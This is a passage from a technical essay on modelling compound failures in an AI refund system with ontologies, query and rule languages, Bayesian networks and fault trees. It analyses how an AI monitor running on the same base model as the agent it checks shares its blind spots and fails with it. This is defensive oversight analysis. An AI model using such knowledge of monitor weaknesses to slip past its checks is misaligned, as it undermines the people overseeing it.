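A claim with a forged receipt on a quiet day does not meet the conditions on the left side, and neither does an honest claim during a long queue. If an analyst enters a hypothetical claim with a forged receipt during a long queue, the reasoner puts it in the class of claims at risk. The left side therefore records that both conditions must be present, which AIRO's own relations could not do.

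The risk from the shared base model is harder to infer, although the graph already holds all the facts. The company wants a general rule that a control is weak if it runs on the same model as the component it checks. This rule links the control, the component and the model to one another in a triangle.

OWL cannot express that shape in general. *Description Logic Rules* (Krötzsch, Rudolph and Hitzler, 2008) explains that the logics behind OWL can only describe links that branch out like a tree. "Someone who works at a university and supervises a PhD student" is a tree because its two branches start from one person and never meet. OWL 2 can also express chains, such as the rule that a parent's brother is an uncle, which the first version could not. But *A Better Uncle For OWL* (Krötzsch, Maier and colleagues, 2011) gives an example that OWL 2 still cannot express, the class of children whose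 parents are married to each other. The child and the two parents form a triangle, as do the control, the component and the model.

A property chain does not get around this. It lets OWL 2 derive that the monitor *shares a model with* the agent, by following the monitor's link to its base model and then the agent's link to the same model in reverse. But the rule should apply only when the monitor both *checks* and *shares a model with* the agent, and OWL 2 cannot require two relations to hold between the same pair. The closest condition it can express is "checks something that shares a model with something", which is true of any control that checks an AI component, because every such component shares a model with itself.

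There is a workaround for models that have names. For a particular Model A, the company can write

∃runsOn.{ModelA} ⊓ ∃checks.(∃runsOn.{ModelA}) ⊑ WeakControl

This is a tree again, because the axiom names the model twice instead of requiring two branches to meet at an unnamed model. The company needs one such axiom for each base model, and a script can generate them. The number of axioms grows quickly with the number of such variables in a rule. A rule with two needs an axiom for every pair of named things, and a rule with three needs one for every triple.

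A database query handles the triangle directly. SPARQL is the standard query language for these graphs, and W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 Query Language* (2025) includes conditions that must hold together, alternatives and negation. The query for the refund system takes three conditions:

```
SELECT ?control ?component ?model
WHERE {
  ?control    :checks  ?component .
  ?control    :runsOn  ?model .
  ?component  :runsOn  ?model .
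}
```

Words with a question mark are variables, and a variable must have the same value wherever it appears. The query returns the monitor, the agent and their base model, and it will return any similar trio that someone creates later.

### Missing controls and new evidence

The refund company would also like to know which risks have no control. Nobody has recorded a control against careless reviews, but under the open-world assumption, an OWL reasoner will not infer that none exists. The same caution applies to the Siemens results. Eight of the 50 axioms did not fire for the HR chatbot, as the researchers correctly expected, but HermiT did not prove that the chatbot is free of those eight hazards. People drew that conclusion by assuming that the questionnaire answers were complete and in the right form. The "modality" error shows how this assumption can fail, since it would keep the hallucination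 rule from firing for a system that plainly produces text.

In OWL, two names may also refer to the same thing unless someone states otherwise. If the company buys a second monitor that runs on "Model B", a reasoner will not infer that Model B is different from the agent's "Model A". This is sensible for AI systems, since a supplier may sell another company's model under its own name.

An analyst can close the gap by adding statements such as "these are all the controls for this risk" and "these two models are different". Somebody has to check each statement and keep it up to date.

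OWL's logic is *monotonic*, meaning that adding facts never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. The reasoner therefore can't withdraw a hazard it has inferred when the refund company adds a control. This is often right, since a second monitor from another supplier doesn't remove the first model's blind spot, and the hazard in the ISO sense is still there. To remove the hazard from the graph, the company has to delete or change a fact used to infer it, for example when replacing the model.

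Monotonicity, which means that new facts never retract old conclusions, is a bigger problem when those conclusions are reassuring. Suppose the company's rule is that a risk is guarded if some control detects it. The reasoner infers that false claims are guarded, because the monitor detects them. Later an engineer records the blind spot that the monitor shares with the agent. The reasoner can now infer that the monitor is a weak control, but "false claims are guarded" stays in the graph. Anyone who queries only for unguarded risks will miss the common cause, even though the graph contains it.

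A better rule would classify a risk as guarded if a control detects it *and nothing marks that control as weak*. The second condition depends on a fact being absent, so it needs a closed-world language.

### Queries, constraints and rule languages

SPARQL queries can test for absence, so they can list every risk with no recorded control. A listed risk may still have a control that nobody recorded, but the company can usually use the list to decide where to look. However, a query gives results only when someone runs it, and it searches only the stored facts unless the database also uses the ontology to infer others.

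The Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) turns such questions into standing requirements. For example, the company can require every risk to have at least one control, and a program called a validator reports each risk without one. *Using the Shapes Constraint Language for modelling regulatory requirements* (2023) describes a similar use, in which validation identifies the experience a sailor still lacks for a particular certificate. SHACL can also detect the triangle. *SHACL validation in the presence of ontologies* (Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus, 2025) explains that SHACL can require that two paths from the same starting point never end at the same thing. In the refund system, one path leads from the monitor to its own model, and the other from the monitor through the agent to the agent's model. Both end at the same base model, so the validator reports a violation.

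SHACL treats missing links as false, but as *SHACL* (2021) points out, it does not assume that the graph contains everything that exists. A validator can flag a listed risk that has no control, but not a risk that nobody listed.

The main difficulty with SHACL is combining it with an ontology. Oudshoorn and colleagues give the example of a constraint that counts people as pet owners only if they have a pet. The data records that Linda has a pet *bird*, and an ontology states that having a pet bird means having a pet. A validator that doesn't use the ontology won't count Linda as a pet owner. Similarly, in the refund graph, the human review *mitigates* false claims, which AIRO treats as a narrower form of *modifies*. If the constraint requires that some control *modifies* each risk, the validator may report that the review is missing. *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere* (2026) explains that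 SHACL tools only have to support reasoning about subclasses, so organisations often run a reasoner and a validator as two separate systems. Methods that combine the two exist, but Oudshoorn and colleagues prove that their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the ontology and constraints. If those are fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the amount of data, so validating a small company's risk graph is unlikely to take too long.

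Rule languages go further, because they add their conclusions to the graph for other rules to use. *SWRL* (Horrocks, Patel-Schneider and colleagues, 2004) proposes a language that combines OWL with if-then rules and can express the triangle. No program can correctly decide every question in the unrestricted combination, so the usual solution is to apply the rules only to things that have names in the graph. If a supplier confirms that two components share a model but won't disclose which one, the analyst has to enter a named placeholder for the model before the rule will apply.

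W3C's *SPARQL 1.2 RL* (2026), a draft from October, defines the newest option, SPARQL-RL. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Rules* (2026), a draft from July, describes what appears to be an earlier version of the same language. SPARQL-RL rules can join conditions freely, build on each other's results and check that a fact is absent, which makes the improved rule for guarded risks possible. The software finishes every rule that could mark a control as weak before it decides which risks are guarded. When an engineer records the blind spot and reruns the rules, the software no longer wrongly classifies the risk as guarded.

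This ordering has a price, which the refund company's feedback loop brings out. The loop could become three rules:

- The review is careless if the queue is long.
- The threshold is high if the review is careless.
- The queue is long if the threshold is *not* high.

The software would have to determine whether the threshold is high before it could decide whether the queue is long, but the threshold depends on the queue. W3C's draft defines no result for a set of rules like this. Adding dates to the facts doesn't help, because the test for such loops depends only on the rules. The company could write separate rules for each week, but they would establish only whether the queue is long or short in a given week, not whether the threshold drifts or settles, which depends on amounts and rates.

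The methods compare as follows on the three problems that a general OWL axiom could not solve:

| Method | Finds a control on the same model as what it checks | Finds a risk with no recorded control | Withdraws a conclusion after a new fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWL 2 reasoner | With one axiom per named model | No | No |
| SPARQL query | Yes | Yes | When someone reruns it |
| SHACL | Yes, as a violation | Yes | When someone reruns it |
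| SWRL, named things only | Yes | No | No |
| SPARQL-RL | Yes | Yes | When someone reruns it |

For a graph the size of the refund company's, a few saved SPARQL queries that run after every update would cover most of this with the least effort.

### Following links and finding causes

Any of these languages can follow links, but the result is not necessarily a map of how failures spread. In an example from W3C's draft, a website's front end depends on an application server, which depends on a database with a known vulnerability. Under one rule, a component is exposed to its own vulnerabilities, and under another, it is exposed to those of anything it depends on. From these rules, a reasoner can derive that the front end is exposed, and it could do the same for a chain of any length.

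This establishes *reachability*, meaning that a path of links leads from one thing to the other. It does not show that an attack on the database would harm the front end, since the reasoner would derive the same statement even if the application server filtered everything that passed through it.

In the refund system, the agent's decision and note go to the monitor, the monitor sends some cases to the reviewer, and the reviewer's decisions set the threshold that determines which cases the monitor passes on. A reasoner with a rule that failures spread along these links will infer that an error in the agent can affect everything after it. That is true, but it doesn't help the company decide where to intervene. Suppose the company makes the monitor read the receipt itself and ignore the agent's note. This weakens the cascade considerably, but the monitor still receives the agent's decision,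 so the link remains and the reasoner infers exactly what it did before.

Reachability, like AIRO's own links, does not show whether several causes must occur together or whether any one of them is enough. To predict what a change would do, the company needs causal and probabilistic models that record how, and how strongly, each effect depends on its causes.

### Letting a language model do the reasoning

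A company might prefer to give its risk graph to a language model and ask in plain English which hazards combine. Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026) tested something similar in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*. They had five language models build graphs from the EU AI Act, NIST's risk framework and a list of security risks for language models, then answer 42 questions about those documents. Each model answered without a graph, with a graph based on AIRO, and with a graph whose categories it had created itself.

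Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Having a graph raised each of the five models' average grades by 0.17 to 0.55 points. The self-made categories did as well as AIRO's or slightly better for three of the five. This comparison is a little unfair to AIRO, because the researchers used only seven of its classes and merged hazards, threats and risks into one. Consequences stay separate, but the graph no longer distinguishes a risk from its source, a distinction that would be necessary for answering some questions about causes.

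The kind of question mattered more. With the AIRO graph, every model's grade for looking up a single item rose, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. On the six questions that required connecting several items, which are closer to reasoning about compound failures, the grade rose for one model, stayed the same for two and fell for two. The smallest model did worse with either graph. It rarely found relevant entries when searching the graph step by step, and its answers sometimes listed facts without connecting them.

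The gains may not come from the graph's links. The models received passages from the original policy documents along with the graph entries, but received neither in the comparison without a graph. Much of the improvement was on questions that reward exact quotation, and the passages alone could explain that improvement. A fairer test would include a condition with the passages but no graph. The models were also small or dated, so stronger ones might connect items better.

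Alternatively, the language model can write a SPARQL query and leave the search to the database. A person can then read the query and run it again. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which eight systems turned questions into queries. The team's own system won, scoring between 0.72 and 0.85 depending on the graph and language, where 1 would mean that every query returned exactly the right answers. The runner-up scored between 0.49 and 0.64. The winner's best result was on a company's graph with only 13 classes and 30 relations, about the size of a small risk ontology. Its calls to the language model cost less than three dollars in total.

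That is good enough for exploring a graph, but a wrong query can return a convincing list. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?*, Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek (2026) tested whether an ontology could expose such mistakes. They had seven language models answer questions about UniProt, a large public database of proteins, and flagged any query that broke the rules of the ontology UniProt's curators publish. The check flagged 18.9% of the wrong answers but also 16.8% of the right ones, so a flag was hardly better evidence of an error than one raised at random.

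Two annotators agreed that, in a sample of 32 false alarms, 17 arose because the ontology did not declare a term that the data uses, and 11 because the check treated missing information as false.

The errors that the checks missed are more worrying for risk analysis. Orzechowski and colleagues altered correct queries to change their meaning but not their form, for instance by replacing a minimum with a maximum. Checks against the curators' ontology caught none of 245 such changes. Among the models' own wrong answers that no check flagged, the most common faults were following the wrong path through the graph and choosing the wrong filter or scope.

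The refund company could easily get a query of this kind. If someone asks which controls share a model with the component they check, a language model might write a query for controls that share a model with *any* other component. Every term in the query would be valid, and for the present system it would correctly return the monitor. The mistake would show only after the company moved the monitor to a different model that some unrelated component also used. A language model that compares the query with the original question is more likely to notice the mistake. In the UniProt study, such a judge caught all 41 changes in meaning it examined. But when the models retried real answers in response to the judge's objections, they spoiled more answers than they fixed. The company would do better to have a person check each important query once, save it, and test it on small graphs with known answers,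 including one in which the monitor and the agent use different models.

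## Adding cause and probability to the graph

The refund company can record that a long queue can cause a careless review, but this link doesn't show how much a longer queue should concern the company. To model a cascade, each link needs a direction, which shows which event causes the other, and a strength, which is the probability of the effect once the cause has occurred. When several links lead to the same event, the graph also needs a rule for combining them. AIRO's *is risk source for* relation provides only a direction.

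The direction of a link matters most when someone wants to intervene. Fumagalli, Engelberg and colleagues point out in *On the Semantics of Risk Propagation* that controlling one type of event changes another only if the first causes the second, and that risk graphs often don't make clear whether a link means causation or correlation. Suppose the refund company receives more claims of every kind in December, including more forgeries. Queue length and the number of forged receipts then rise together, and a graph built from correlations would link them. Hiring another reviewer would shorten the queue, but customers would submit just as many forgeries.

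### One drawing, two meanings

Suppose two arrows point to "careless review", one from "long queue" and one from "misleading note by the agent". For any given claim, the queue is long with probability 0.3 and the note is misleading with probability 0.2, independently of each other. If either is enough to make the review careless, the probability of a careless review is

1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.44.

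If the failure requires both causes, its probability is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The drawing is the same in both cases, but one probability is about seven times the other. If both causes are required, the company can prevent the failure by removing whichever is cheaper to remove, but if either is enough, it has to deal with both.

ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to logical facts and rules, makes the analyst choose. In the tutorial ProbLog's *Tossing coins*, all conditions within one rule must hold, while separate rules with the same conclusion are alternatives. The version in which either cause is enough looks like this:

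```
0.3::long_queue.
0.2::misleading_note.
careless_review :- long_queue.
careless_review :- misleading_note.
```

The sign `:-` means "if". For the version that takes both causes, a single rule replaces the last two lines:

```
careless_review :- long_queue, misleading_note.
```

Both results assume that the causes are independent. If the company knows only the two separate probabilities, the chance that both causes are present could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, and the chance that at least one is present could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. Ignoring dependence can therefore lead the company to underestimate the risk more when a failure requires both causes, since the true probability could be more than three times 0.06.

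ProbLog treats separate probabilistic facts as independent, but an analyst can represent a common cause by using one fact in two rules. Suppose 10% of false claims exploit a blind spot that the agent and the monitor share, and each independently misses 5% of the rest. Each then misses 14.5% of false claims. Both miss 10.2%, whereas multiplying their individual rates as if they were independent would give 2.1%. The monitor misses about 71% of the false claims that the agent misses. A query can find the shared model, but someone still has to estimate the 10%.

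### What a probability belongs to

*The Common Ontology of Value and Risk* (COVER; Sales, Baião and colleagues, 2018) helps clarify what such numbers describe. It treats risk as a possible chain of events that would hurt somebody's goals. A *threat event* can cause a *loss event*, and an *object at risk* takes part in the loss. In the refund system, a customer submitting a forged receipt is a threat event, the false payment is a loss event, and the company's money is the object at risk. The same payment is a success for the forger, so the ontology ties each assessment to a particular person or organisation.

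COVER has two kinds of likelihood. *Triggering likelihood* is how likely a type of situation is to set off a type of event, as when a long queue sets off a careless review. *Causal likelihood* is how likely a type of event is to cause another type, directly or indirectly. Both apply to types of events or situations, not to individual ones. Because causal likelihood includes indirect causes, an analyst who assigns a probability to the whole route from a forged receipt to a false payment, then adds the steps in between with their own probabilities, may count the same route twice. Sales and colleagues acknowledge that COVER lacks concepts for mitigation and control, so on its own it can't represent the monitor as a safeguard.

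Many risk graphs mix types of events with particular things. Fumagalli, Engelberg and colleagues give the example of a graph with the nodes "Anna", "Car" and "Failed Presentation". A probability on the link from "Anna" to "Failed Presentation" means little unless someone specifies what Anna does or what happens to her. The researchers also asked five cybersecurity analysts which questions their tools could not answer. One question was about the risk of an event that shares an object with other events. The refund company faces this question with its shared base model.

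*On the Semantics of Risk Propagation* recommends two separate graphs. For the refund company, the knowledge graph would record that the agent and the monitor run on the same base model. The probability graph would contain only types of events, such as "the agent accepts an altered receipt" and "the monitor raises no alarm". The base model has no probability of its own, but it explains why those two events depend on each other.

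*Beyond Risk Propagation* (Mosca, Fumagalli and colleagues) develops this into a schema in which *leads to* connects events, *participates* connects an object to an event, and *part of* connects parts to wholes. The schema separates likelihood from impact and records who made each assessment and the goal they had in mind. For example, one assessor may worry that an attack will corrupt a database, while another worries that it will make the database unavailable. The schema stores likelihoods, but other tools must calculate them.

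### Learning the links from incident news

In *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026) try to obtain both the links and their probabilities from news about AI incidents. They adopt three concepts from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A *hazard* is an event that may cause loss, a *vulnerability* is the susceptibility of whatever is exposed, and an *exposure* is a condition in which something at risk may suffer harm. In their example of an AI system that screens job applicants, the hazard is the rejection of a candidate, poor training is its "driver", and an annotation error is the "root driver". The applicant's ethnicity is the vulnerability, and legal principles are the exposure.

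Fumagalli and colleagues state that their concepts map directly onto those of AIRO and COVER, but the fit with AIRO is loose. Poor training is a hazard in the ISO sense, but rejecting a candidate looks more like a consequence. The prototype uses a list of terms rather than a formal ontology. The researchers suggest that an ontology might make the extraction more accurate and the model more expressive, but leave this to future work.

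They set seven requirements for such a model. Users should be able to:

1. assign an AI technology to one of the AI Act's risk levels;
2. identify the hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures behind that level;
3. report details such as the system's purpose, its deployer and the people exposed;
4. see how all these items relate to each other;
5. follow the interactions, for instance from a hazard to its drivers;
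6. calculate the size of a risk using adjustable thresholds;
7. retrieve statistics, such as the probability that one hazard is correlated with another.

None of the seven asks whether several drivers have to be present together.

The model represents interactions with a single ProbLog relation, *interacts*. In the example, it links the rejection to poor training, poor training to the annotation error, the error to the applicant's ethnicity, and ethnicity to the legal principles. The first two links run from effect to cause. The third can't be causal, since neither the annotation error nor the applicant's ethnicity causes the other. A rule joins the links into chains, and a chain's probability is the joint probability of its links. Like AIRO's links, *interacts* cannot record that two drivers are dangerous only in combination. ProbLog could express this in a rule, as the careless review shows,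 but Fumagalli and colleagues describe no such rule.

The model calculates each link's probability by dividing the number of times its source and target occur together by the number of times the source occurs. The paper labels this P(source | target), the probability of the source given the target, but it is actually the probability of the target given the source. The two can differ widely. Suppose that 40 reports mention poor training, 10 mention a rejected candidate, and 8 mention both. Poor training then appears in 80% of the reports about rejections, but rejections appear in only 20% of the reports about poor training. If the source is the item where *interacts* starts, the formula gives the 80%. That figure might help someone trace the origin of a rejection, but it does not predict what poor training will lead to.

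### What the prototype computed

A user collects the texts and removes duplicates, a language model extracts the concepts, and a person checks them. A script then turns the results into a ProbLog model. If the user can't answer their questions with the ProbLog model, the process returns to the extraction step.

For their prototype, Fumagalli and colleagues took news from the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). They compared three small language models on 100 hand-annotated news items and chose Google's Gemma 3. The paper does not state how many news items went into the final model.

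It reports probabilities for the risk level of facial recognition: 0.333 for "unacceptable", 0.167 for "high", 0.167 for "limited" and 0.333 for "minimal". As few as six classifications, split 2, 1, 1 and 2 across those levels, could produce these figures. If there were only six, a 95% confidence interval for "unacceptable" would run from about 4% to 78%. The model also outputs a recommendation to monitor any system whose probability of "unacceptable" is at least 0.3. With six classifications, changing one of the two from "unacceptable" to another level would remove that recommendation.

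The AI Act sorts systems largely by use, so facial recognition can fall into several risk levels depending on who uses it and why. The four probabilities therefore describe the mix of uses in the news sample, not how often facial recognition harms anyone. The paper also reports no probability for any chain of hazards.

Fumagalli and colleagues present the prototype as evidence that the approach is feasible, not that each choice in it was the best one. They warn that unreliable or biased news could distort the model, and they call for more varied sources, larger language models and many more hand-annotated examples. They describe their vocabulary and their rules for risk levels as preliminary. They also leave open how best to identify interactions and estimate their probabilities, the steps that matter most for analyzing compound failures.

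### Why news frequencies are not causal strengths

More data would not solve every problem, because incident news leaves out the occasions when nothing went wrong. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models keep only the AI-related news events that they classify as incidents or hazards. A poorly trained system that causes neither harm nor alarm therefore never enters the data. To estimate how often poor training leads to harm, an analyst would need to count those systems too.

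*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) explains that a raw incident count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often each use causes harm. A database entry may also stand for one case or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports, for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but the estimated number of such conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few of the 2025 entries summarised many cases. They therefore estimate trends in harm and exposure separately, and give no answer when the evidence is too weak.

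The choice of what to report adds its own bias. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that the media favour surprising or controversial incidents, and that a single prolific contributor often supplies most of the reports on an incident in the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) coded one primary failure for each of 1,331 incidents involving children and did not count contributing failures, which is the most serious limitation for studying compound failures. Coding the refund company's loss this way, as "agent accepted forged receipt", would leave the long queue out of the statistics.

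Restricting the data to failures can also create spurious patterns. If either a long queue or a misleading note is enough for a careless review, 1,000 claims with the earlier probabilities will produce 440 careless reviews on average: 240 with only a long queue, 140 with only a misleading note and 60 with both. In a database of these reviews, 45% of cases have a misleading note, but only 20% of the cases with a long queue do. Someone who trusts these frequencies would conclude that long queues protect the company from misleading notes, although the two are independent. If a careless review requires both causes, every case in the database has both, and a long queue seems to guarantee a misleading note.

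News frequencies can still suggest links to investigate. To estimate how strong those links are, the refund company would do better to use its own logs, which include the uneventful days, and to audit a random sample of payments that raised no alarm. It could also test a cause directly, for instance by adding a second reviewer on randomly chosen days. Some combinations may be too rare for these methods, in which case the company has to ask experts to estimate the probabilities.

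### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph without loops in which each node has a table of probabilities, one for every combination of states of the nodes that point to it. The table for a careless review might look like this:

| Long queue | Misleading note | Probability of a careless review |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | 0.2 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Here each cause is a small problem alone but a large one in combination, and neither of the two simple rules can represent this. With the earlier probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 for the causes, a review is careless 10.6% of the time. About half of the careless reviews come from the 6% of claims where both causes are present. The company can also reason from effect to cause. When it discovers that a review was careless, the probability that the queue was long rises from 0.3 to 0.74.

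The company could also write this network in ProbLog, with one rule for each row of the table. ProbLog's documentation does this for a burglar alarm, with a probability of 0.7 for a burglary, 0.2 for an earthquake, and 0.9 for the alarm ringing if both happen. Fumagalli and colleagues use the same three numbers in an illustration about poor training and wrong annotation, so readers should not treat them as estimates about AI.

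The drawback is the size of the tables. As *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* explains, the number of probabilities generally grows exponentially with the number of causes. Each additional yes-or-no cause doubles the table, so three causes require 8 probabilities and ten require 1,024. A company is unlikely to have enough data or time to estimate that many probabilities for one event.

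### The noisy-OR shortcut

The most common way to shrink the table is the *noisy-OR* assumption. Each cause that is present gets its own chance of producing the effect, and this chance does not depend on which other causes are present. The probability of the effect is then

1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

with one factor for each cause that is present. The base rate p₀ covers causes outside the model. Ten causes now require eleven numbers instead of 1,024.

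A noisy-OR can closely approximate a full probability table. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (2013) describes a network for diagnosing apple trees, in which late pruning, late fertilisation or a warm autumn can cause late-season growth. The researchers first obtained a probability for each of the eight combinations of causes, and a noisy-OR with a base rate gave almost the same values. An extended version, for causes with several levels, replaced another table of 18 numbers with 5 and again came very close. The main benefit is that people have fewer numbers to estimate. *A New Look at Causal Independence* (2013) points out that if software expands these few numbers back into a full table, the calculations become no easier.

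In the refund system, the assumption would hide the compound risk the company needs to know about. Noisy-OR combines the separate probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 to give a 0.28 probability that a long queue and a misleading note together cause a careless review, whereas the table has 0.9. The error is worse for pure joint conditions, where neither cause can produce the failure alone. Both separate probabilities are then zero, so noisy-OR gives the failure a probability of zero even when both causes are present. Noisy-OR also cannot represent a cause that weakens another, because adding a cause never lowers the probability.

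An analyst can correct this without going back to full tables everywhere. *Causal Modeling* (2013) adds *synergy* terms for sets of causes that together do more, or less, than independence predicts. An extra factor of (1 − 0.86) for the pair would raise the 0.28 to about 0.9. A noisy-AND handles effects that require all of their causes. But the analyst first has to know which causes interact. The risk graph can help, because the query for shared models also finds where independence is least safe to assume. The company can estimate those combinations in full and use noisy-OR for the rest.

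### Unrolling a feedback loop

A Bayesian network can't contain the refund company's feedback loop as it stands, so each week gets its own copy of the threshold, the queue and the review. This week's threshold affects this week's queue and review, and the review affects *next* week's threshold. Every arrow then points forward in time, so the graph has no loop.

Unlike the logical rules, the unrolled network can show whether the threshold drifts or settles. Suppose the threshold is either normal or high and starts normal. In one version of the company, a high threshold shortens the queue, which quickly restores careful reviews. A normal threshold becomes high the following week with probability 0.6, but a high one stays high with probability only 0.2. The probability of a high threshold is 0.6 in the second week, 0.36 in the third and 0.46 in the fourth, and it settles near 0.43.

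In another version, the high threshold mainly hides the false claims that would have led the company to lower it. A normal threshold becomes high with probability 0.1, but a high one stays high with probability 0.95. The probability of a high threshold climbs slowly towards 0.67, and a high threshold lasts 20 weeks on average. Both versions have the same arrows, so nobody could tell from the arrows alone which one the company has.

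A year requires 52 copies of the nodes, but the analyst needs to estimate the probabilities only once if they stay the same from week to week. Simplifying to two levels means the graph can't show a threshold that keeps rising.

### Causal paths without numbers

Some schemes show what causes what, but not how strongly. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws a flowchart for each of six risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control over AI, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Each flowchart runs from a hazard through an event to its consequences. In the biological example, the hazard is an AI tool for designing biological agents, which a malicious actor uses to help design, produce and release a pathogen. The flowchart shows where measures could interrupt this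 sequence, either early, by limiting what the tool can do, or late, by making a pandemic less likely or less severe.

Chin also describes each risk along seven dimensions, including whether it is intentional, whether it involves one AI agent or several, and whether its causal path is linear. Gradual loss of control counts as non-linear because many small disruptions weaken society until one of them triggers a catastrophe. The paper assigns no probabilities or severities and follows one scenario per risk. It also analyses the six risks separately, although Chin notes that they can combine. In Chin's example, an AI race could bring an authoritarian regime to power, and that regime could then launch a cyberattack on autonomous weapons.

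Reid and colleagues' framework for AI agents that work across organisations focuses more on controls. Its causal path runs from *risk factors*, which are conditions that make a failure more likely, to failures and then to consequences. Prevention controls come before the failure and recovery controls come after it. *Assurance activities* check whether those controls work. The other controls depend on *foundational controls*, such as identity checks and logs.

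This last category fills a gap in AIRO, which has no way to record that one control depends on another. In the refund system, the case file is such a dependency because the monitor and the reviewer both work from it. If the file is incomplete, the company is less able to detect a false claim and less able to stop the payment. A diagram that shows the monitor and the reviewer as separate barriers, without the file they share, would miss this common cause.

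Reid and colleagues also identify who can apply each control. They distinguish systems where one organisation governs every agent, systems where several organisations follow shared rules, and open environments with no central authority. The refund company governs its own agent and monitor, but customers may start using their own AI agents to submit claims. The company can't retrain or inspect those agents, so it has to rely on controls in its own systems or on standards that others also adopt.

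The framework assigns no probabilities. It allows one risk factor to contribute to several failures and one failure to have several risk factors, but it does not specify whether those factors must occur together. Its arrows are therefore ambiguous in the same way as the two that point to "careless review". Once an analyst has decided which factors must occur together for each failure, they can use a fault tree to list the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause that failure.

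## Checking combinations with fault trees, event trees and bow-tie diagrams

An analyst finds the minimal cut sets of a failure by first drawing a fault tree. The analyst starts from one unwanted event and works backwards to the smaller events that could produce it, specifying at each step how those events combine. Bell Labs introduced the method in the 1960s to analyse a ballistic missile (Ruijters and Stoelinga, *Fault Tree Analysis*).

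### Building the tree

The unwanted event in a fault tree is the *top event*. The *gates* below it show how other events lead to it. An event above an AND gate occurs only if all the events directly below the gate occur, while an event above an OR gate occurs if at least one of the events directly below that gate does. The tree ends at *basic events*, whose causes the analyst does not trace.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002, updating the 1981 *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues) tells analysts to look for the immediate causes of each event and to finish one level before starting the next. In its example, device D passes a signal to E. If E receives nothing, the immediate cause is that D sent nothing. An analyst who goes straight to "D received nothing" misses the case in which D received a signal and failed to pass it on. Another rule, "No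 Miracles", forbids analysts to count on lucky breakdowns. For example, the refund company can't assume that its payment software will happen to crash whenever a forged receipt arrives.

For the refund company, the top event is that it pays a false claim. The agent must accept the claim, and either the monitor or the reviewer must fail to stop it:

```
The company pays a false claim
  AND
    A: the agent accepts the claim
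    No check stops the payment
      OR
        M: the monitor raises no alarm
        R: the reviewer would approve the claim
```

To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes the tree as a formula and multiplies it out:

A and (M or R) = (A and M) or (A and R).

The minimal cut sets are therefore {A, M} and {A, R}. All three events together also produce a false payment, but {A, M, R} is not minimal because removing either M or R leaves a cut set.

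Software does the same for large trees, usually with faster methods. Because the number of minimal cut sets can grow exponentially with the number of basic events, analysts often search only for the small ones. Ruijters and Stoelinga explain that a large set is usually unlikely, since many parts would have to fail at once. Ignoring large sets is risky, however, when parts can fail from a shared cause. For example, the failures of five AI checks form a large cut set, but if all five checks are built on the same model, one blind spot could defeat them all.

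The two cut sets also show a weakness in the company's design. Neither the monitor nor the reviewer backs up the other, so once the agent has accepted a false claim, a mistake by either one is enough to cause a false payment. Suppose instead that an alarm blocked the payment outright and the reviewer checked every payment that raised no alarm. Some honest customers would have their refunds blocked, but a false payment would require all three mistakes. The OR gate would become an AND gate, and {A, M, R} would be the only minimal cut set.

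### Calculating the risk of the new design

Suppose the agent wrongly accepts a false claim in 0.02 of all cases, the monitor misses 0.10 of the agent's errors, and the reviewer misses 0.20 of the errors they see. These numbers are invented. If the three failures are independent, the probability of a false payment under the new design is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.0004,

or 40 false payments in 100,000 claims.

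The current design's cut sets have probabilities of 0.002 and 0.004. Their sum, 0.006, is slightly too high because it double-counts claims that both the monitor and the reviewer would miss. The exact figure is 0.0056, or 560 false payments. Adding cut sets gives a good approximation only when failures are rare. Ruijters and Stoelinga give an example with ten independent cut sets, each with a probability of 0.1, where the sum is 1 but the true probability is 0.65.

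On these figures, the new design would reduce false payments by a factor of 14. But the agent and the monitor run on the same base model. Suppose 40% of the agent's errors come from a weakness that the monitor shares and therefore always misses, and the monitor's miss rate of 0.10 holds only for the other 60%. Its overall miss rate is then

0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.46,

and the probability of a false payment is 0.02 × 0.46 × 0.20 = 0.00184.

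An analyst can build this into the tree by adding the shared weakness as a separate basic event, joined by OR gates to the other reasons for the agent's and the monitor's failures. The new tree has two minimal cut sets. One contains the shared weakness and the reviewer's mistake, with a probability of 0.008 × 0.20 = 0.0016. The other contains an ordinary error by the agent, an ordinary miss by the monitor and the reviewer's mistake, with a probability of 0.012 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.00024. About 87% of false payments would come from the first combination, where the reviewer is the only protection.

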